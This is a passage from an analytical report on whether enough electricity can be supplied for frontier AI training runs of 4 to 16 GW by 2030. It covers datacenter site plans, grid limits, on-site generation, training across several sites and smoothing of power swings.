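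Pilz and colleagues projected the power of whole machines rather than of single training runs. Their trend starts with the 300 MW of Colossus in March 2025 and doubles each year, reaching 9.6 GW in March 2030. Construction has kept up so far. The trend gives about 710 MW for June 2026, when Colossus 2 already had 946 MW of IT power. The largest site that Epoch AI expects for May 2028 has 2.3 GW, somewhat less than the 2.7 GW on the trend, though companies could still announce larger ones. This projection has the best record of the five to date, but even if it proves correct, that would not show that any single run used the whole machine.

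Cottier and colleagues forecast a 1 GW run in 2028, which is within EPRI's range for January of that year. Neither forecast has failed, because a run could reach 1 GW in 2028 even after slow growth in 2026.

Most new work in 2026 has been about total demand. Blanford's *Powering Intelligence* presents updated EPRI scenarios in which all US data centers use 9–17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. These projections are about 60% higher than those EPRI made in 2024. They cover every kind of data center and don't estimate the power draw of a single training run, so they don't update the 4 to 16 GW forecast.

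Total AI capacity provides a useful check on the forecast. EPRI put worldwide AI capacity at 10 GW in 2025 and more than 100 GW in 2030. Grok 3's 150 MW was 1.5% of the 2025 total. If the total in 2030 is 100 GW, a 4 GW run would be 4% of it and a 16 GW run 16%. The largest run's share of all AI computing would have to grow rapidly, because the forecast has the run's power growing 2.2x to 2.9x a year while the total grows 1.6x to 1.7x.

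A 16 GW run is hard to reconcile with the way developers divide their machines. A company that gave a quarter of its capacity to its largest run would need 16 GW in total for a 4 GW run and 64 GW for a 16 GW run. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. One company could plausibly have 16 GW by 2030, but to use 16 GW in a single run, it would have to either control most of the world's AI capacity or be willing to put nearly all its own machines on one model for months.

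The forecast has also become harder to meet. If the largest run at the end of 2026 still draws 150 to 300 MW, as Grok 4's training run may have, power draw must grow 2.4x to 3.0x a year to reach 4 GW by January 2030, and 3.8x to 4.7x a year to reach 16 GW. The historical growth rate would be enough to reach 4 GW only if an undisclosed run draws about 390 MW or more at the end of 2026.

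## Whether several gigawatts can be supplied to one run

The forecast of 4 to 16 GW for 2030 describes demand. It assumes developers will find the power, and it includes no power plants, transmission lines or construction schedules. EPRI notes that training data centers cannot keep doubling in size forever. How far they can grow depends on how much power a single site can get and how well a run works when developers spread it over several sites.

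### What limits a single site

Grid operators have to approve a data center's connection to the grid before construction can begin. The wait now exceeds five years in some US regions (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, 2026). It can reach seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*).

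Transmission lines set another limit. The highest-capacity lines in the US carry 6–7 GW over long distances, and a data center has to share them with other customers. China, India and the European Union have some direct-current lines that carry more than 10 GW.

Few power plants could supply a run of several gigawatts on their own. A run that peaked at 4 GW and averaged 70% of that would use 2.8 GW on average, more than the average output of the largest US plant, Grand Coulee, which has a capacity of about 7 GW. In 2024 John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but 5 GW would "take some work".

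Scarce equipment slows the construction of new plants. Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines, and multi-year backlogs for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. A turbine ordered in December 2026 with a four-year wait would arrive at the end of 2030, so new gas plants that serve a run in January 2030 will mostly need turbines already ordered.

High prices may not end the shortage quickly. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains that a turbine or transformer factory pays off only if demand lasts for decades. In the early 2000s turbine makers expanded for a boom in electricity demand that then collapsed, and the excess capacity almost bankrupted them.

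### The sites planned through 2028

Epoch AI lists four record sites after 2026. The table shows their facility power, calculated from IT power with a PUE of 1.2, alongside EPRI's trend line for the power of the largest run, which grows 2.2x a year.

| Site | Date | IT power | Facility power | Largest run on trend | Run as share of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2027 | 1,531 MW | 1,840 MW | 440 MW | 24% |
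| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | January 2028 | 1,676 MW | 2,010 MW | 850 MW | 42% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | March 2028 | 1,925 MW | 2,310 MW | 1,000 MW | 43% |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | May 2028 | 2,263 MW | 2,720 MW | 1,130 MW | 42% |

Until mid-2028, a run on the trend would need less than half of the largest site's capacity. If nobody built a site bigger than Fairwater, a run on the trend would need all of Fairwater's capacity by around June 2029. For the largest site to supply a 4.1 GW run in January 2030, its capacity would have to grow about 1.3x a year after May 2028, or 2.0x a year if the run could use only half the site. A 16 GW run would require growth of 3.0x a year even if it used the whole site, which is faster than the record has grown since 2024.

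Construction has tended to run a little late. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February. But until March 23, no site had more than 626 MW of IT power, or about 810 MW of facility power at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.3. New Carlisle was therefore about two months late, and Colossus 2 between one and four months late.

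Fairwater Wisconsin may have slipped further. Epoch AI originally expected it to be fully operational by September 2027, eight months before it is now due to reach 2,263 MW, though the two dates may not refer to exactly the same stage. Hyperion's first phase is still due in January 2028. If the largest run fell eight months behind the 2.2x trend, it would draw about 2.4 GW in January 2030 instead of 4.1 GW.

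Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from groundbreaking to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of these times, including the one-year figure for Colossus 2, rely on projected dates for reaching 1 GW. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images or permits, and estimates capacity largely from the cooling equipment. The true cooling capacity of a given set of equipment could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other evidence, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 or less.

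At the slow end of that range, a site that broke ground after May 2026 would not have its first gigawatt by January 2030. A 4 GW run at one site on that date would therefore probably need a campus already under construction. One candidate is a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming, which its developer, Crusoe, says can expand to 10 GW.

### Power plants at the data center

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. According to Ostrovsky, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center in Memphis online in 122 days. CSIS notes that the rented mobile generators cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighborhoods.

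In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, partly because a plant of that size needs a large gas pipeline. Plans have since grown. In 2026 Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of generation on the customer's side of the utility meter across several projects, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron, according to SemiAnalysis. Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. These figures are rated capacities, and a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for repairs and breakdowns, so it can support less computing than its total rating suggests.

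Solar panels with batteries are another option. Newkirk and colleagues compared them with off-grid gas plants and grid connections across the continental US, using measured power data from AI training. They counted both the cost of electricity and the value of the computing that a developer loses while waiting for power. Solar was rarely the cheapest on electricity cost alone. When the lost computing was included, a solar design that keeps the whole site on direct current had the lowest cost in 85% of locations, or 55% if developers could build gas plants faster than the study's main case assumes.

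Solar would be difficult at 4 GW, however. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a run that averages 2.8 GW needs more than 11 GW of panels, even before battery losses. Total US generating capacity grew by 41 GW in 2024.

### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get 4 GW in one place could connect several smaller sites. The simplest method is data parallelism, which repeats four steps:

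1. Every site holds a full copy of the model and takes a share of the next batch of training data, in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. Each site processes its share and calculates a gradient, which contains one number for every parameter and shows how to adjust it.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them.
4. Every site makes the same adjustment to its copy of the model, and the next batch begins.

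Only the gradients have to travel between sites. If the sites cannot do anything else during the exchange, each one adds this much time:

Exchange time = amount of data ÷ bandwidth + network length × delay per kilometer

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, works through an example with 10 GW spread over 23 sites. The sites are next to existing gas power plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fiber links them in a ring. They hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs, enough to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute of Grok 4, in 100 days.

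The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, a full gradient is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. If the sites are connected in a ring, each one passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbors, so each link carries roughly one full gradient per update, regardless of the number of sites.

How often the exchange happens depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but increasing the batch beyond a certain size hardly improves the model's progress. Epoch AI puts this limit at 1.1 billion tokens for a run this large, which means 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. The exchange has to be short compared with that interval.

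| Connection between sites | Bandwidth | Time to send one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Business internet line | 10 gigabits per second | 32 hours |
| MAREA transatlantic cable | 200 terabits per second | 5.8 seconds |
| Epoch AI's design | 6 petabits per second | 0.19 seconds |

Even a link with the capacity of a transatlantic cable, 200 terabits per second, would more than double the training time. At 6 petabits per second, 30 times that capacity, each exchange of gradients between sites takes about 0.22 seconds. Distance accounts for only 24 milliseconds of this, because light travels a kilometer of fiber in 5 microseconds. The exchanges add at most five days to a 100-day run, and less if the sites start sending gradients before they have calculated them all.

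The network connecting the data centers would make up less than 0.2% of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber and $120 million for the switches, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the servers.

The batch size is probably the least certain input. The design assumes batches 17 times as large as the largest used to train DeepSeek-V3, which were 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of the size Epoch AI assumes, the sites would have to exchange gradients every 1.2 seconds, and the exchange could slow training by 18% instead of 5%. The developer could compensate with a faster network, which would still cost little compared with the servers.

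Finding the power may be harder than moving the data. Many of the 23 plants have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand peaks. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of the electricity it could in a year. At peak times, a data center next door would compete for power with the customers the plant exists to serve. Epoch AI concedes that these plants are unlikely to provide so much capacity to data centers, and uses them to indicate how much power is available nearby. A 4 GW run would need much less, and by Epoch AI's figures, the seven plants with the most spare capacity could supply it.

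#### What developers have done so far

Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Epoch AI's rough estimate for the cluster is 20–200 MW, with a central value of 40 MW. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its large AI data centers in different regions for training. EPRI says synchronization over 15–50 miles has already been demonstrated. Nobody has publicly reported a run across distant sites at anything close to a gigawatt.

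Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they rely on training across distant sites. Long links add points of failure, and a network that crosses state lines needs permits from many authorities. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that might need more communication than long links can carry. Reinforcement learning makes distant sites more practical, however, because it is easier to divide among them than pretraining is.

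Under the 2028 plans, a first run of about 4 GW might combine New Carlisle and Colossus 2, both of which Anthropic uses. Together they should have almost 3.5 GW of IT power by March 2028, or about 4.1 GW with cooling. They are about 800 km apart, less than the distance in Nvidia's test. Anthropic would have to take over the shares of Colossus 2 that SpaceX and Cursor use, and combine Amazon's chips with Nvidia's in one run. OpenAI would also need several Stargate sites for a run of this size. Epoch AI projects that Stargate will have more than 9 GW across seven US sites by 2029, an average of 1.3 GW each, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026.

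### Power swings

The power supply for a run must handle large swings in demand as well as the average load, because all the chips pause together. When they stop to exchange gradients or save a copy of the model, their draw can fall almost to idle. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that these drops can happen anywhere from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

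According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), an H100 that drops from 700 W to about 100 W reduces the load on the grid by 667 W, after allowing for losses in the power supply, so 100,000 of them dropping together reduce it by 66.7 MW. A fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10–20 MW per minute, according to *EasyRider*, so it would need more than three minutes to follow a change that the chips make in milliseconds. A 4 GW run that swung in the same proportion would change its load by about 1.5 GW.

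The rhythm of the swings matters as well as their size. Parts of a power grid have natural frequencies at which small, regular pushes build up into large oscillations, as they do on a playground swing. Choukse and colleagues distinguish three ranges:

| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| below 1 Hz (cycles per second) | regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
| 1–2.5 Hz | neighboring power plants, or units within one plant |
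| 7 to over 100 Hz | the shafts of turbines and generators |

Most of the measured fluctuation from training was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz can occur during the computing phases, which overlaps with the range for turbine shafts.

Such oscillations can travel long distances. In January 2019, a malfunctioning power plant in Florida produced swings of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators took it out of service. Choukse and colleagues write that the event caused no serious disruption, but *EasyRider*, apparently describing the same event, reports damage to generators hundreds of miles away. The unsmoothed swing of a 4 GW run would be about seven times as large as the swings in Florida.

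#### How developers smooth the load

One remedy is to give the chips pointless work during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that starts extra matrix multiplications when a GPU's activity drops, and it slowed training by less than 5%. Meta uses a simpler version that runs all the time and reduces its load when the real work needs the chip. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on a 150 MW cluster of 83,000 GB200s, where it eliminated the pulses from training and reduced performance by less than 3%. The extra work wastes up to 800 W per GPU during a pause and raises the run's average draw closer to its peak.

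Chip makers have also added controls. Nvidia lets operators set a minimum power level for its GB200 chips and limit how fast their power draw rises or falls. The newer GB300 systems add capacitors, which cover interruptions of up to about 60 milliseconds. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the smoothing features built into some Nvidia racks last only one to two years, depending on use. This is one reason Oracle adopted a software filler.

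Batteries avoid most of the waste by storing energy when the chips pause and releasing it when they restart. The *EasyRider* prototype spreads a sudden change in power draw over 30 seconds or more without modifying the training software. But the tests ran at 10 kW, and a modern AI rack can draw more than 100 kW. A large battery at the edge of the site protects the grid from slower swings, but not the wiring inside the data center.

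Power swings therefore look solvable by giving up a few percent of performance or adding some equipment. Splitting a run among sites does not remove them, since all the sites still pause together. Smoothing also does not help if a whole site suddenly disconnects. In July 2024 a transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused 1.5 GW of data centers to drop off the grid at once, and operators had to take emergency measures. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has found that losing 2.0–2.6 GW of data centers simultaneously could set off cascading blackouts. A single 4 GW run in Texas would exceed that threshold.

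### Is power the binding limit?

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 newsletter by four Epoch AI researchers, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives the main economic reason, which is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

A developer should be willing to pay a large premium for power that arrives sooner, because electricity costs much less than the data center it runs. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center, including the chips, at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, or $6 billion a year over five years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of constant use costs about $0.9 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would add about 13% to the combined annual cost, while a one-year delay would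 forgo $6 billion worth of equipment use.

The existing grid could also supply more than it does now. According to one study that Epoch AI cites, it has room for 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. A training run could tolerate such short interruptions, although Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already cut their use this way if it were easy. Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global expect data centers to outgrow the grid's capacity but still get the power they need, because suppliers who can deliver it quickly will earn a premium.

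Ardestani and colleagues at Meta disagree. They call electricity the most significant bottleneck in AI, ahead of chip supply. Meta limited its GB200s to 960 W each instead of 1,200 W to fit more of them into a fixed power budget, which raised the cluster's total output by 10%. A company short of chips but not of power would have run each one at full speed. CSIS reports that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own.

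These positions are partly compatible. Meta's evidence concerns a site whose power supply is already fixed, while Epoch AI's argument concerns the supply that money can add over several years. It is harder to tell whether money can shorten the delays enough. Blanford warns that equipment shortages and slow permitting could hold back both power plants and transmission lines, and that announcements of data centers indicate what is in development, not how much power the sites will soon draw. EPRI's scenarios for 2030 range from 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity in US data centers of all kinds, depending on how many projects developers complete. In the highest scenario, the US would have to build gas plants at more than twice the recent rate.

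Politics could also slow construction in ways that are hard to fix with money. 404 Media reports that residents have begun to fight new data centers, partly over the cost of electricity. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in early 2026 and that data centers caused up to a quarter of the increase, though some observers blame flawed forecasts by PJM, the region's grid operator. In January 2026, a White House council and 13 governors urged PJM to enable $15 billion of new power plants, according to Energy Risk's *US power markets grapple with surging AI demand*. *EasyRider* notes that some projects have failed to win approval because of the instability that training can cause.

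Total US capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle to a single run. A 4 GW run would need about 3.4 GW of IT power, which is 3–6% of the US capacity in EPRI's scenarios. A power shortage is more likely to delay such a run by a year or two, or force it to be split between sites, than to prevent it. A 16 GW run would need as much power as six sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin, and no developer has announced a schedule that would bring that much power together by January 2030.
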